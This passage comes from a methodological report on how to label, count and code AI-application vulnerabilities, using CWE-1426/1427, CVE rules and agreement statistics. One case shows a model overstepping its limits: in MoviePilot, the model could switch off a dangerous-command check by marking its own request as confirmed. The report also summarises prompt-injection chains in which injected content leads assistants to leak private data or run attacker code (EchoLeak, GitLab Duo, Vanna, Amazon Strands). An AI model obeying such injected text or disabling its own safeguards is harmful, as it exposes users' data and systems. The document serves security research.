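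MITRE also argues there that many real cases resemble ordinary injection flaws, except that the vulnerable component receives its input from the model instead of directly from the attacker. It compares them to second-order SQL injection, in which an application stores an attacker's text and later uses it unsafely in a query. Nobody treats the storage step as a separate root cause. The comparison fits the port tool, because the shell would treat the argument the same way whoever sent it. It fits EchoLeak less well, because a stored string stays as the attacker wrote it, whereas Copilot's model selected private data and wrote a new address containing it.

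A few CNAs use CWE-1426 even though its use is discouraged. In July 2026 GCVE listed three records under it, including CVE-2025-62453, which let an authorised attacker bypass a security feature of GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. Another, reproduced in GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, is CVE-2025-31363 in the chat program Mattermost. Mattermost's AI plugin didn't restrict which domains the model could ask it to contact, so a user could extract data through prompt injection from servers that the victim could reach. CWE-1426 makes this flaw look specific to AI, although a label for unrestricted outgoing requests would have recorded it as a conventional one.

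### Moving up the hierarchy

Analysts often replace detailed labels with their broader parent labels so that the counts are large enough to compare. CWE-1427 then becomes CWE-77, a conventional category.

In a hypothetical set of 200 records, 20 (10%) carry CWE-1427, the model-specific label, 30 (15%) carry CWE-78, the label for operating-system command injection, and 150 carry unrelated labels. CWE-1427 and CWE-78 are both children of CWE-77, the label for command injection. If an analyst moves both up one level, command injection accounts for 25% of the records and model-specific weaknesses for none, even though no one has reassessed any case.

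The parent of CWE-1426, by contrast, is a pillar, CWE-707 (improper neutralisation). An analyst who combines labels at class level has no class to put it in, so the table would still show CWE-1426, the AI label that MITRE discourages, but not CWE-1427, the one it allows. Combining labels at pillar level would merge both with SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

Other official groupings cause similar problems. MITRE puts both entries in a broad injection category that it created to track trends across software. In April 2026 it also published CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a view of 17 weaknesses relevant to AI products. The view has one group for weaknesses specific to AI technology and another for general software weaknesses, and CWE-1426 and CWE-1427 appear in both. Adding the two groups' records together would therefore count every prompt injection twice. The view also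 lists "excessive agency", which OWASP names as a risk of language-model products, as another name for CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges. An analyst could reasonably give that conventional label to Thacker's assistant, which could send email without asking.

It is safest to keep the CNA's label and the combined category in separate columns. Analysts who need class-level totals can remove the CWE-1427 records first and report them separately. They should also record the catalogue's version. According to CWE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 added 16 weaknesses, deprecated three and replaced the term "category" with "grouping". Version 5.0 also lets MITRE record that two weaknesses overlap, which may eventually suit these cases better than a strict parent-child relationship.

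### Labels in published records

The table compares chains whose records or descriptions name a weakness. Most of the 2026 records come from GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, and the first GitLab record comes from another copy of the GCVE list. The entry for Vanna, a library that uses a model to write database queries, gives MITRE's reading of the case, taken from an example in its catalogue.

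| Identifier and product | What the attack does | Weakness named |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3303, GitLab | Extracts the contents of a private issue | CWE-1427 |
| CVE-2024-3402, ChuanhuChatGPT | Gets the chat page to run a script from the model's output | Cross-site scripting |
| CVE-2024-5565, Vanna | Runs the attacker's Python code in place of code for a chart | CWE-1427, then CWE-94 |
| CVE-2024-12911, LlamaIndex | Creates a file through a database query | SQL injection |
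| CVE-2025-31363, Mattermost | Extracts data through unrestricted requests | CWE-1426 |
| CVE-2025-32711, Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Sends private data out in an image address | "AI command injection", in the description |
| CVE-2025-54994, port tool | Runs a shell command through a tool argument | Command injection |
| CVE-2026-78379, Amazon Strands Agents Tools | Runs Python code without the user's consent | CWE-1427 |
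| CVE-2026-77931, MoviePilot | Runs shell commands planted in outside content | CWE-1427 |
| CVE-2026-96893, GitLab | Makes an AI agent run commands attributed to other users | CWE-1427 |
| CVE-2026-123653, DeepSeek-Reasonix | Injects text through documents that the agent loads | CWE-1427 and CWE-349 |

The port tool and MoviePilot chains both end with an attacker's command in a shell, but their records carry different labels. The port tool's is labeled as command injection. MoviePilot's only label is CWE-1427, although its title and description also use the term "command injection". A program that sorts records by label will therefore count MoviePilot as model-specific, though someone reading the title may not.

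The difference is partly defensible. MoviePilot's tool exists to run commands, so its flaw was not a failure to keep something like a port number out of a command. But the application also had a check meant to block dangerous commands, and the model could switch it off by marking its own request as confirmed. That is an ordinary design error, because the check relied on the component it was supposed to restrain.

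The Amazon record has the same pattern. The tool asked a person for consent before running Python code, but a crafted prompt could bypass this by sending the request through a second tool with the consent setting switched off. Amazon labelled it CWE-1427 and fixed it in version 0.8.5. The described defect is in how the tools pass settings to each other, so a conventional label for bypassing an authorisation check would also have been reasonable.

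MITRE's entry for CWE-1426 gives an example of a chain in which a graphical interface for ChatGPT checks its input but not the model's output, leading to cross-site scripting. The official description of the ChuanhuChatGPT flaw closely matches this example, but the flaw's record lists only the cross-site scripting.

The table has too few records to give a percentage, and they were chosen because they show different labels. Among these records, a search for CWE-1427 would miss LlamaIndex and the port tool, and a search for conventional labels would miss MoviePilot and the Amazon tool. An analyst needs to run both searches and read the descriptions.

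### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also develops AI models and software, argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that CVEs should usually not be filed against models. It sorts proposals for model CVEs into three groups. Some concern the software that loads or serves the model, such as unsafe handling of user sessions. Others concern the supply chain, such as tampered model files, which NVIDIA would track by other means. The rest concern statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data or responding badly to hostile input, which NVIDIA does not regard as vulnerabilities under the CVE definition.

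For each proposal, NVIDIA asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and repair it, rather than only repeat that all models are open to a known kind of attack. It thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. The main exception is a model deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour, because the altered model file is a distinct object that people can track.

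NVIDIA's argument rests partly on a comparison with SQL injection, where it blames the application and not the database. A model has no equivalent of parameterised queries, so rule 4.2.14 supports NVIDIA's position only if careful application design counts as a secure way to use a model.

NVIDIA also says that CVEs exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but under CVE rule 4.2.7, CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available. The lack of a fix is therefore not enough to exclude a model, although NVIDIA's question about whether an identifier would help anyone is still a good one. If Russell is right that Claude refused methods that worked on Copilot, an entry for a particular model version might help customers choose, but it would be out of date as soon as someone found a new wording.

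NVIDIA's argument is about which product a CVE should name, so accepting it in full doesn't prevent anyone from counting model-specific weaknesses. A CVE for an application can carry CWE-1427, as the GitLab records do. A study that counts only CVEs filed against models will find almost no model-specific weaknesses, mostly because of the filing convention.

### What the CVE Program has said about AI

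The CVE Program has been moving in a similar direction to NVIDIA. Its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that its AI working group presented a draft playbook that October on when issues such as prompt injection should receive identifiers. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. Board members discussed the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, which is mainly what the dispute over prompt injection is about.

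The August 2026 rules contain no special provision for prompt injection. Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs to treat the type of technology, including artificial intelligence, as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an identifier, so a vendor can't refuse a report, nor a researcher demand an entry, merely because the flaw involves a model. A month before the rules took effect, participants at the program's AI conference identified gaps in how CNAs assign identifiers and add detail to records. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) reports no clear consensus on how far broader changes should go.

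A recommendation in separate CVE Program guidance on AI-assisted vulnerability research is more useful for mixed chains. It asks CNAs to record, where they can, the configuration, the assumed exposure, the login requirements and anything the attack needs from the surrounding deployment. For the port tool, the record would state whether anyone could reach the server over a network and whether the client showed the user the full argument before running it. An analyst could then tell from the record whether the attack needed the model, which they couldn't tell from the weakness label alone.

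## Coding many cases so that two people agree

Mapping EchoLeak took seven rows and a judgement on each. A study of several hundred records needs the same judgements in a shorter form that a second person can repeat independently. In this process, called coding, each coder reads a record and fills in fixed fields according to written rules, the codebook. The team first has to decide what counts as one case.

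### What counts as one case

Suppose an attacker uses all three leaks in Thacker's email assistant against one company, and researchers later report fifty wordings of the injected email. A study could count three vulnerabilities, one incident or fifty findings.

| Unit | What it splits | What it merges |
|---|---|---|
| CVE entry | Flaws that a developer can fix separately, and the same mistake in separate products | One library flaw across all the products that include it |
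| Advisory | One flaw that several databases describe | Several flaws, if a vendor covers them in one notice |
| Incident | One flaw that attackers use on several occasions | Every flaw and product involved in one attack |
| Reported finding | Different wordings that reach the same flaw | A whole chain, if a researcher reports it as one |

Ma and colleagues collected 3,790 records from GitHub's advisory database, NVD and OSV, and almost a quarter were duplicates. They merged records that listed each other as aliases, then those that linked to the same code change or discussion, and checked the rest by hand, which left 2,888 vulnerabilities. Skipping this step would give extra weight to open-source flaws, which are the most likely to appear in all three databases.

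Datasets also differ in what they count as an "incident". Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, analysed the 6,639 records that OWASP compared with its practitioners' vote. About 95% came from vulnerability databases, which list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, and only 342 came from a collection of reported AI harms. Lambros argues in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) that people file a CVE for a specific flaw in a specific version of a product, whereas an injection often lacks a version number, a patch or a vendor who accepts that something is wrong. Studies that draw their cases from CVE records will therefore tend to undercount injections.

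To determine which component was at fault, the best unit to code is a single vulnerability, as the CVE rules count it, even if no one has filed a CVE entry. The team can list related advisories, incidents and findings in extra columns.

### The codebook

The codebook below replaces the single "cause" column with separate fields. The last two columns show how a coder might fill them in for two familiar cases.

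| Field | Permitted values | LlamaIndex, CVE-2024-12911 | Port tool, CVE-2025-54994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | User's prompt; content the model reads; ordinary request; loaded file; unknown | User's prompt (inferred) | Unknown |
| Does every known route need the model? | Yes; no; unclear | Yes | No |
| Does this attacker need the model? | Yes; no; unclear, with the attacker's starting access | Yes, a user of the product | Yes, a stranger on the internet |
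| Weaknesses present | All that apply: obeying injected text; each conventional flaw, with its CWE number; faulty filter; insecure default | Obeying injected text; SQL injection | Obeying injected text; command injection |
| Fix location | Model; prompt or search; tool permissions; sink; default setting; none; unknown | Sink (from a published account of the patch) | Sink (inferred) |
| Impact | Disclosure; unauthorised change or action; code execution; loss of service; wrong judgement; none | Unauthorised change (a new file) | Code execution |

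The coder notes whether each entry rests on a patch or test, on somebody's account, or on inference. Anyone who wants a single cause can still derive one from these fields by a stated rule, and others can apply a different rule to the same data.

Coders will differ in how readily they record a weakness, so the codebook needs a threshold. The removal test is a workable one, and it would exclude EchoLeak's instruction not to mention the email.

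### Rules for the hard cases

If an attacker can reach the sink both with and without the model, the coder answers "no" to the question about every route and answers the question about this attacker separately. Ma and colleagues give clear examples in which no attacker needs the model. Ordinary requests could exploit a file-writing flaw in the chat interface Open WebUI (CVE-2024-7034), and a request parameter set the address that a LiteLLM server contacted (CVE-2024-6587). If the record includes only the route through the model and nobody has tried a direct one, the coder answers "unclear".

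A user who injects text only into their own session often harms nobody else, and the impact is then coded "none". That changes if the model's output acts on something that belongs to another person. Langroid, a library for building agents, evaluated an expression that the model had written, which let an attacker run commands (CVE-2025-46725). An attacker gains nothing by running commands on their own laptop, but a visitor to a company's hosted version could take over its server. System prompt leaks are harder to code, because VulnCheck gave one a CVE entry while Microsoft rejected another. Giving these leaks a separate impact value lets readers include or exclude them.

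When an attacker bypasses a filter, the coder asks whether the attacker found a specific error in it or only reworded the text. In EchoLeak, the coder ticks "faulty filter" for the gap in the link filter but not for the injection detector, in line with the CVE rule on inherently imperfect detectors. MoviePilot's check on dangerous commands also counts as faulty because the model could switch it off.

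An insecure default counts as a weakness if the vendor shipped the setting and changing it would have stopped the attack. If a customer replaced a safe setting with an unsafe one, the coder records that in a note. The coder ticks cross-site scripting for ChuanhuChatGPT, even though the case resembles an insecure default, because its developers had introduced a coding error by switching off protection that the chat component offered.

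When a company silently repairs a hosted service, coders record the fix location as "unknown". If they instead enter the component that seems easiest to change, they present an assumption as a finding. They can put a likely location in a second column marked "inferred". If these cases were left out, a count by fix location would describe mainly open-source software.

Some records contain too little detail to reconstruct the chain, and even a public patch may not help. *VulInstruct* (2025) reports that human evaluators and a language model disagreed on 9 of 50 explanations of vulnerabilities. Some of the disagreement arose because patches changed code upstream of the flaw. Without a demonstration of the attack, even experts found it hard to locate the vulnerable branch.

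Ma and colleagues leave unclear cases out of the model-dependent group. That is sensible for a set of repair tests, but a study that does the same when calculating a share counts every record with too little information as independent of the model. Suppose that, of 200 records, the model is necessary in 10, unnecessary in 150 and unclear in 40. The share that needs the model is 5% if none of the unclear cases need it, 25% if they all do, and about 6% if the study drops them. A study should give all three figures. The CWE CVE Benchmark, a community project for testing tools that assign CWE labels, similarly requires results with and without low-information records.

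### One label or several

In single-label coding, each record gets one category, so the shares add up to 100%. The coder has to count a mixed chain as either an injection or a conventional flaw, and that choice changes the totals. In multi-label coding, the chain counts as both, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

Shifat and colleagues sorted 100 GitHub advisories into OWASP's categories and gave 37 of them more than one label. Of the 136 OWASP labels, 18 are prompt injection, so it appears in 18% of the advisories but makes up only 13% of the labels. Both percentages are correct, so readers need to know which one a study reports.

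Their data also show how much allowing only one label per advisory could change the result. Of the 18 advisories labeled prompt injection, 10 were also labeled improper output handling, 10 were also labeled excessive agency, and 7 had all three labels. Thirteen therefore had at least one of the other two. If the rule had been to choose output handling or excessive agency wherever either applied, the injection count would have fallen from 18 to 5 or fewer, with no change in anyone's understanding of the cases.

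Lambros and Wilson had three language models each give every record a single label, either one of 20 categories or out of scope. After human checks, they estimated that 93% of the records filed under prompt injection belonged there, but only 31% of those filed under hidden context exposure. They explain that many attacks involve both, because attackers expose the hidden context to write a better injection. Better classifiers might reduce these errors, but they couldn't determine which label to keep when two apply.

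Multi-label coding suits this question because it shows which chains are mixed. An analyst can reduce several labels to one later, but can't recover labels the coders never recorded.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two coders independently sort 100 records into "model-specific" and "conventional". They agree that 2 records are model-specific and 92 are conventional. Each coder also labels 3 records model-specific that the other labels conventional.

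| | Coder B: model-specific | Coder B: conventional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: model-specific | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Coder A: conventional | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 2 + 92 = 94 records, so raw agreement is 94%. This is less impressive than it looks, because two people who wrote "conventional" almost every time would also agree often. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct for chance with the same formula:

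(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They differ in how they estimate chance agreement. For kappa, the analyst supposes that each coder hands out labels at random, at the rate that coder actually used. Each coder called 5% of the records model-specific. They would both say "model-specific" by chance in 0.05 × 0.05 of cases and both say "conventional" in 0.95 × 0.95:

chance agreement = 0.0025 + 0.9025 = 0.905

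kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095 = 0.37

AC1 starts from the idea that coders guess only on some records, and that guessing is rarer when one label dominates. With p as the average share of records that the coders call model-specific, it puts the proportion of guesses at 4p(1 − p), which is 0.19 here. Two people guessing between two labels agree half the time, which gives 2p(1 − p):

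chance agreement = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

AC1 = (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.845 / 0.905 = 0.93

When both coders use two labels in the same proportions, kappa's and AC1's estimates of chance agreement always add up to 1. If both coders had called half the records model-specific and still disagreed on 6, the two estimates would be equal, and kappa and AC1 would both be 0.88. As one label becomes rarer, kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0. At the coders' actual rates, the 6 disagreements are most of the 9.5 expected by chance under kappa but a small part of the 90.5 expected under AC1.

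Statisticians disagree about which estimate is right. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Gwet rejects kappa's premise that all the ratings are random, while Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve when the cases are nearly all alike. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compares such statistics over a million two-by-two tables and favours AC1 over kappa. However, its benchmark coefficient depends only on raw agreement, not on how rare a label is, so the comparison was likely to favour a statistic that does not penalise rarity.

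Each statistic can mislead on its own. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a case in which two raters agreed on 13 of 14 items and kappa was 0.00. AC1 can instead be too high. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that it can be positive even when coders label at random. If both coders in the example had each picked 5% of the records at random, their expected agreement would be 90.5%, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.90. An AC1 of 0.93 is therefore weak evidence that the coders can recognise a model-specific case.

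Kappa is also unstable with so few positive cases. If coder B changed one label to match coder A's "model-specific", kappa would rise from 0.37 to 0.52, but AC1 only from 0.93 to 0.94. A study should therefore report both statistics and the four counts behind them. From the counts, readers can see that the coders agreed on 2 of the 8 records that either called model-specific, which is the most useful figure for someone who wants to know the share of model-specific records.

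Fields with more than two values need a more general formula. For AC1, *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives chance agreement as the sum of p(1 − p) over all categories, divided by the number of categories minus one.

In the weaknesses field, coders can also agree by leaving the same boxes blank. If they disagree on two of five boxes, their raw agreement is 60%, but adding 45 boxes that neither would ever tick raises it to 96%. Menzner and Leidner note that shared blanks are some evidence of agreement if the coders considered each label. Calculating agreement for each weakness separately is safer than publishing one figure for the whole codebook.

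### What to do with disagreements

The coders should discuss each disputed record and settle on a final label, but keep the first-round labels in separate columns. Shifat and colleagues measured agreement before they reconciled their labels, and got a kappa of 0.76 and an AC1 of 0.95. Agreement measured after reconciliation would be perfect, so it wouldn't show whether the categories had been clear.

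In the worked case, each coder would report a share of 5%, but the share both supported is 2% and the share at least one supported is 8%. A reader who saw only the totals would think the coders had agreed completely. The final figure after discussion will normally fall between 2% and 8%, and one persuasive or senior coder could move it.

It also helps to record why each disagreement happened. If a coder missed a sentence in the advisory, the mistake isn't evidence of a problem with the codebook. If both read the same sentence and drew different conclusions, the rule needs rewriting. If the record didn't contain the answer, both coders should have entered "unclear". Menzner and Leidner say that writing a codebook usually takes several rounds of trial coding and revision, and that some disagreements reflect real differences of interpretation that a study should preserve. After changing a rule,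 the team should test it on fresh records, because the coders will remember the old ones.

### Can coders rely on published CWE labels?

A team could save much of this work by copying each record's CWE label. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) checked how well NVD's labels fit the evidence for 15,556 open-source vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2026. The study's tool uses language models to read the advisory, patch and code, choose a label, and then judge whether NVD's label is defensible.

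| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| NVD's label is the same as the tool's | 49.70% |
| The two labels overlap, for example because one is broader | 25.01% |
| NVD's label is defensible on another reading | 6.36% |
| The evidence contradicts NVD's label | 3.63% |
| The tool is wrong and NVD is right | 15.30% |

The first figure understates the quality of the labels. The tool can choose only entries that MITRE allows for mapping, so it cannot match the 2,536 records labeled with a discouraged or prohibited entry. It also matched the accepted label in only 85 of 100 test cases, which the researchers had chosen because the correct label was clear. Two of the researchers reviewed the 564 records in which the evidence seemed to contradict NVD and confirmed 434 errors, or 2.8% of the whole set.

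Labels are often imprecise but seldom plainly wrong, and their precision depends on who assigned them. The share of exact matches varied by about 70 percentage points between assigning organisations. If the mix of organisations filing AI vulnerabilities changed, the distribution of labels could therefore change even if the flaws stayed the same.

The most common confirmed error, at 23.1%, was labeling the consequence instead of the cause. In another 19.5%, the label for an injection flaw named the wrong interpreter, such as a database instead of Python.

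One of their examples, CVE-2024-25639, is a mixed chain. An AI application displayed the model's reply without sanitizing it, so text injected through an untrusted document could run a script in the user's browser. The original labels were for cross-site scripting, and NVD added CWE-77, command injection. Nong and colleagues count the addition as an error because the attack involved no system command. But MITRE's notes on CWE-1426 suggested CWE-77 for most cases of prompt injection, so NVD's analyst may have meant to record the prompt injection. If so, deleting CWE-77 would remove the only label that refers to the model's part in the attack.

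Human coders do somewhat better on a narrower subject. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026), a study of flaws in a technology for running small programs inside the Linux kernel, reports 81% agreement in a blind check of its CWE labels. Most disagreements were between closely related categories.

Short descriptions make consistent labelling harder. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar problem in severity scoring, where Microsoft gave different settings to two vulnerabilities with identical descriptions. Microsoft may have had good reasons, but a coder who has only the description can't see them.

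In mixed chains, analysts who choose closely related categories can still disagree about whether a case is model-specific. The CWE CVE Benchmark requires partial credit for such near matches. For example, CWE-1427 (prompt injection) and CWE-78 (operating-system command injection) are both children of CWE-77. If one analyst labeled MoviePilot CWE-1427 and another labeled it CWE-78, they could earn partial credit despite disagreeing completely about whether the case is model-specific. The team should therefore calculate agreement on the model's necessity from the field that records that judgment, without using the CWE hierarchy.

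## Counting the same cases by entry point, fix location and impact

Once coders have filled in separate fields for each record, a study can count the same records under several rules and measure how much the model-specific share changes. The twelve public vulnerabilities below were hand-picked for this purpose. In nine of them, the attack as published goes through a language model. The other three, in Transformers, Open WebUI and LiteLLM, are the flaws described earlier that an attacker can exploit without the model.

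The set is hand-picked, so the shares below don't generalize to AI software in general. Adding more file-loading flaws, for example, would lower most of them. The differences in share between the counting rules are more informative, because they come from particular kinds of case that the rules would classify differently in any set. Those differences would be smaller in a set with fewer mixed chains.

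### The rules and the arithmetic

| Rule | A case is model-specific if |
|---|---|
| Entry point | The attack enters through text that the model obeys |
| Fix location, strict | The change that stopped the attack was to the model or its prompt |
| Fix location, broad | As in the strict rule, or developers changed code that handles the model's output |
| Impact | The harm lies in the model's output or decision, and not in disclosure of data or execution of code |

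The entry-point rule applies to the route that the record or the discoverer describes, even if other routes exist. In the strict fix rule, "prompt" includes everything the application gives the model, so a change to what its search retrieves counts as a change to the prompt. Code that handles the model's output includes filters, pages that display answers, and programs that run queries or expressions the model writes. The impact rule fits cases such as Thacker's log-reading assistant, where the harm is a wrong verdict.

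None of these rules asks whether the attack needs the model, or whether it also needs a conventional flaw. Three formulas cover those questions. Let N be the number of cases, M the number that need the model on every known route, and S the number of those M cases that have no conventional flaw:

inclusive share = M/N

exclusive share = S/N

disputed part = (M − S)/N

The inclusive share estimates the fraction of attacks that would fail if models never acted on an attacker's text. The exclusive share is the fraction that would still work if developers fixed every conventional flaw. If N is 200, M is 20 and S is 4, perfectly resistant models would stop 10% of the attacks and perfect conventional code would stop 98%, which adds up to 108%. The extra 8% is the disputed mixed chains, which either improvement would stop.

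A fractional count divides each mixed chain among its defects. The analyst gives the model's link a credit c in each case and takes the average:

fractional share = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)/N

The credit is 0 if the attack doesn't need the model and 1 if there is no conventional flaw. If the chain has n necessary defects, the credit is 1/n, the Shapley value worked out earlier for chains with no alternative routes. When every mixed chain has exactly one conventional flaw, the sum simplifies to (M + S)/(2N), which is halfway between the exclusive and inclusive shares, or 6% in the 200-case example. With longer chains, the fractional share falls below the halfway point.

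### Twelve cases under every rule

In the table, "Yes" means the case is model-specific under the rule in the column heading, and a question mark means the answer is unclear from the published evidence. The columns "Needs the model" and "No conventional flaw" give M and S.

| Case | Entry point | Needs the model | No conventional flaw | Fix, strict | Fix, broad | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
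| CVE-2025-32711, Copilot (EchoLeak) | Yes | Yes | No | ? | ? | No |
| GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf, port tool | Yes | No | No | No | ? | No |
| CVE-2024-5565, Vanna | Yes | Yes | No | ? | ? | No |
| CVE-2024-3303, GitLab | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? | No |
| CVE-2024-12911, LlamaIndex | Yes | Yes | No | No | ? | ? |
| CVE-2024-3402, ChuanhuChatGPT | ? | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| CVE-2025-46725, Langroid | Yes | Yes | No | No | ? | No |
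| CVE-2025-5273, mcp-markdownify-server | Yes | ? | No | No | ? | No |
| CVE-2025-9141, vLLM | ? | Yes | No | No | ? | No |
| CVE-2024-11394, Transformers | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| CVE-2024-7034, Open WebUI | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| CVE-2024-6587, LiteLLM | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Sixteen of the 72 cells are doubtful, and eleven of those concern the repair.

The entry point is uncertain in two cases. GCVE's *CVE-2024-3402* (2024) doesn't explain how an attacker gets the script into ChuanhuChatGPT's answers. A chatbot may write web code because a user asked for help with a web page, without any injected instruction. The entry point is also unclear for vLLM, a program that runs language models for other software. Ma and colleagues place the flaw in the code that interprets the model's tool calls, which shows where the output goes but not what made the model produce it.

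The port tool counts as "Yes" for entry because its OSV advisory describes a route through the model, and as "No" for needing the model because a direct call also works. The same may be true of the server in CVE-2025-5273, but it is unclear whether a direct call would work there.

### The GitLab case

CVE-2024-3303 is the hardest of the twelve cases to classify. An attacker posts a comment with hidden instructions on a public issue in GitLab, a service for hosting code. When a victim asks GitLab's assistant, Duo Chat, about that issue, the model copies text from a private issue the victim can read and puts it in the address of a harmless-looking link. If the victim clicks the link, the attacker's site receives the text.

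*Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* (joaxcar, 2024) reports two issues: the chat treated comments as part of its prompt, and it displayed links to any outside site. The report describes the injection, which worked about one time in three, as probably hard to fix. It describes the links as easy to fix, and suggests blocking them, allowing only approved sites or warning users before they leave GitLab.

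It is debatable whether unrestricted linking is a conventional flaw. Comments on most websites can link anywhere, and few people would report that as a vulnerability. The links became dangerous only because a stranger could make the model put private text into one, as with the missing approval step in Thacker's email assistant. An analyst who accepts this argument will put GitLab in S, as an attack with no conventional flaw, while one who regards a missing check on outgoing links as an ordinary design error will leave it out of S.

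EchoLeak did nearly the same harm, yet it has a clear "No" in that column because Microsoft had built a link filter and the filter had a gap. A vendor that tries to block outside links and makes a mistake is therefore counted as having a conventional flaw, while a vendor that never tried may not be. The exclusive share can rise because products lack safeguards, so it is not a measure of how well developers write the surrounding code.

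It is also unclear how GitLab fixed the flaw. GitLab announced the fix under a heading that mentions only prompt injection, and the official description in CIRCL's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025) lists the affected versions but not what changed. Willison reports that GitLab responded to a separate attack on Duo, which leaked data through an image, by limiting links and images to trusted domains. A similar fix here would count as model-specific under the broad rule but conventional under the strict one. Changing how Duo adds comments to its prompt would count as model-specific under both.

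### Why the repairs are so hard to code

Microsoft published no details of how it fixed EchoLeak. One reported option keeps outside communications out of Copilot's answers. If that option stopped the attack, the fix was a change to the prompt, and EchoLeak would count as model-specific even under the strict rule. If a better link filter stopped it, EchoLeak would be model-specific only under the broad rule.

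Vanna's case is uncertain for a different reason. The published descriptions suggest where a repair belongs, but the fix rules depend on what somebody actually changed. The library has a model write Python code to chart the answer to a user's question, then runs the code. JFrog's *Vanna prompt injection RCE* (2024) explains that the chart feature is on by default, so an application that passes outside input to the library's "ask" function lets an attacker run code. The official title in GCVE's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024) names prompt injection, but the label is for code injection. A separate record on the same function, reproduced in Vulners' *CVE-2024-5826 Remote Code Execution via Prompt Injection in vanna-ai/vanna*, gives the root cause as the lack of a sandbox.

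For LlamaIndex, neither published account of the repair involves the model or its prompt, so the strict cell is a firm "No". Restricting the database would count under the broad rule, but moving the engine to the experimental package would not, because the same code would still run the model's queries.

Langroid, mcp-markdownify-server and vLLM each have a firm "No" in the strict column because a change to the model or prompt alone would have failed the replay tests that Ma and colleagues used. The entries in the broad column remain uncertain because the tests don't show which code changed.

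The two tool servers add a problem of definition. A tool that receives its arguments from a model handles model output in one sense, but the same code handles arguments from every other caller. An analyst has to decide whether this counts as handling model output before coding the cases, because the decision affects every MCP server flaw with the same structure.

LlamaIndex is also the only case whose impact is hard to classify. According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-12911* (2025), the attack can create files and stop the service, and the severity score assumes no loss of confidentiality, so the harm is neither disclosure nor code execution. The harm probably isn't in the model's output either, because running the query creates the file, but an analyst who sees the query itself as the harmful decision could place it there. Analysts who call any harm other than disclosure or code execution model-specific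 would also include Open WebUI's file-writing flaw, in which the model plays no part.

### The resulting shares

Each range in this table runs from the count that treats every doubtful cell as "No" to the count that treats every one as "Yes".

| Rule | Without doubtful cells | With doubtful cells | Share of the 12 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | 7 | 9 | 58% to 75% |
| Inclusive (M/N) | 7 | 8 | 58% to 67% |
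| Fractional | 3.3 | 4.3 | 28% to 36% |
| Fix location, broad | 1 | 9 | 8% to 75% |
| Fix location, strict | 0 | 3 | 0% to 25% |
| Impact | 0 | 1 | 0% to 8% |
| Exclusive (S/N) | 0 | 1 | 0% to 8% |

The measured share of model-specific vulnerabilities depends heavily on the counting rule. Most of the twelve are model-specific by entry point but hardly any are by impact, even though there is no disagreement about how the attacks work. The disputed share, (M − S)/N, is between 50% and 67%, so the classification of at least half the set depends on the rule.

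The lower fractional figure counts EchoLeak as 1/3, following Ravia's count of three vulnerabilities, and each of the other six cases that certainly need the model as 1/2, for a sum of 3⅓. The higher figure adds half a case for mcp-markdownify-server and another half for GitLab, whose injection gets full credit if linking wasn't a flaw. Using the longer EchoLeak map, in which six links break a rule, would lower both figures by about 1.4 percentage points.

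The broad fix rule gives the widest range, with the likely value somewhere in the middle. ChuanhuChatGPT certainly counts, because its developers repaired the message display. Langroid, LlamaIndex and vLLM probably count too, bringing the share to 4 of 12, or 33%. Treating tool code as code that handles model output adds the two tool servers and raises the share to 50%. EchoLeak, Vanna and GitLab would raise it to 75%, but only if their unpublished repairs also meet the rule. Reading the patches would eliminate most of the range.

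### The cases that move

Transformers, Open WebUI and LiteLLM are conventional under every rule. The other nine all move.

The port tool is the only case that certainly falls differently in the entry-point and inclusive counts, because its published route starts with an injection but the attack doesn't need one. If the test is instead whether a stranger on the internet needs the model, both tool servers join M and the inclusive share rises to 9 of 12, or 75%.

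The port tool could also be dropped from the set. If the server enforces its declaration that a port is a number, the described attack fails and N falls to 11. The entry-point range becomes 55% to 73% and the inclusive range 64% to 73%. Removing one questionable case lowers one share and raises the other, so researchers have to establish which cases are real before comparing rules.

EchoLeak, Vanna, LlamaIndex and Langroid are model-specific by entry and by need, but not in the exclusive count, because each has a conventional flaw. Under the strict fix rule, LlamaIndex and Langroid are certainly not model-specific, while the classification of EchoLeak and Vanna depends on unpublished repairs. GitLab could be model-specific in five of the six columns, more than any other case. The exception is impact, because the harm is an ordinary leak of private data.

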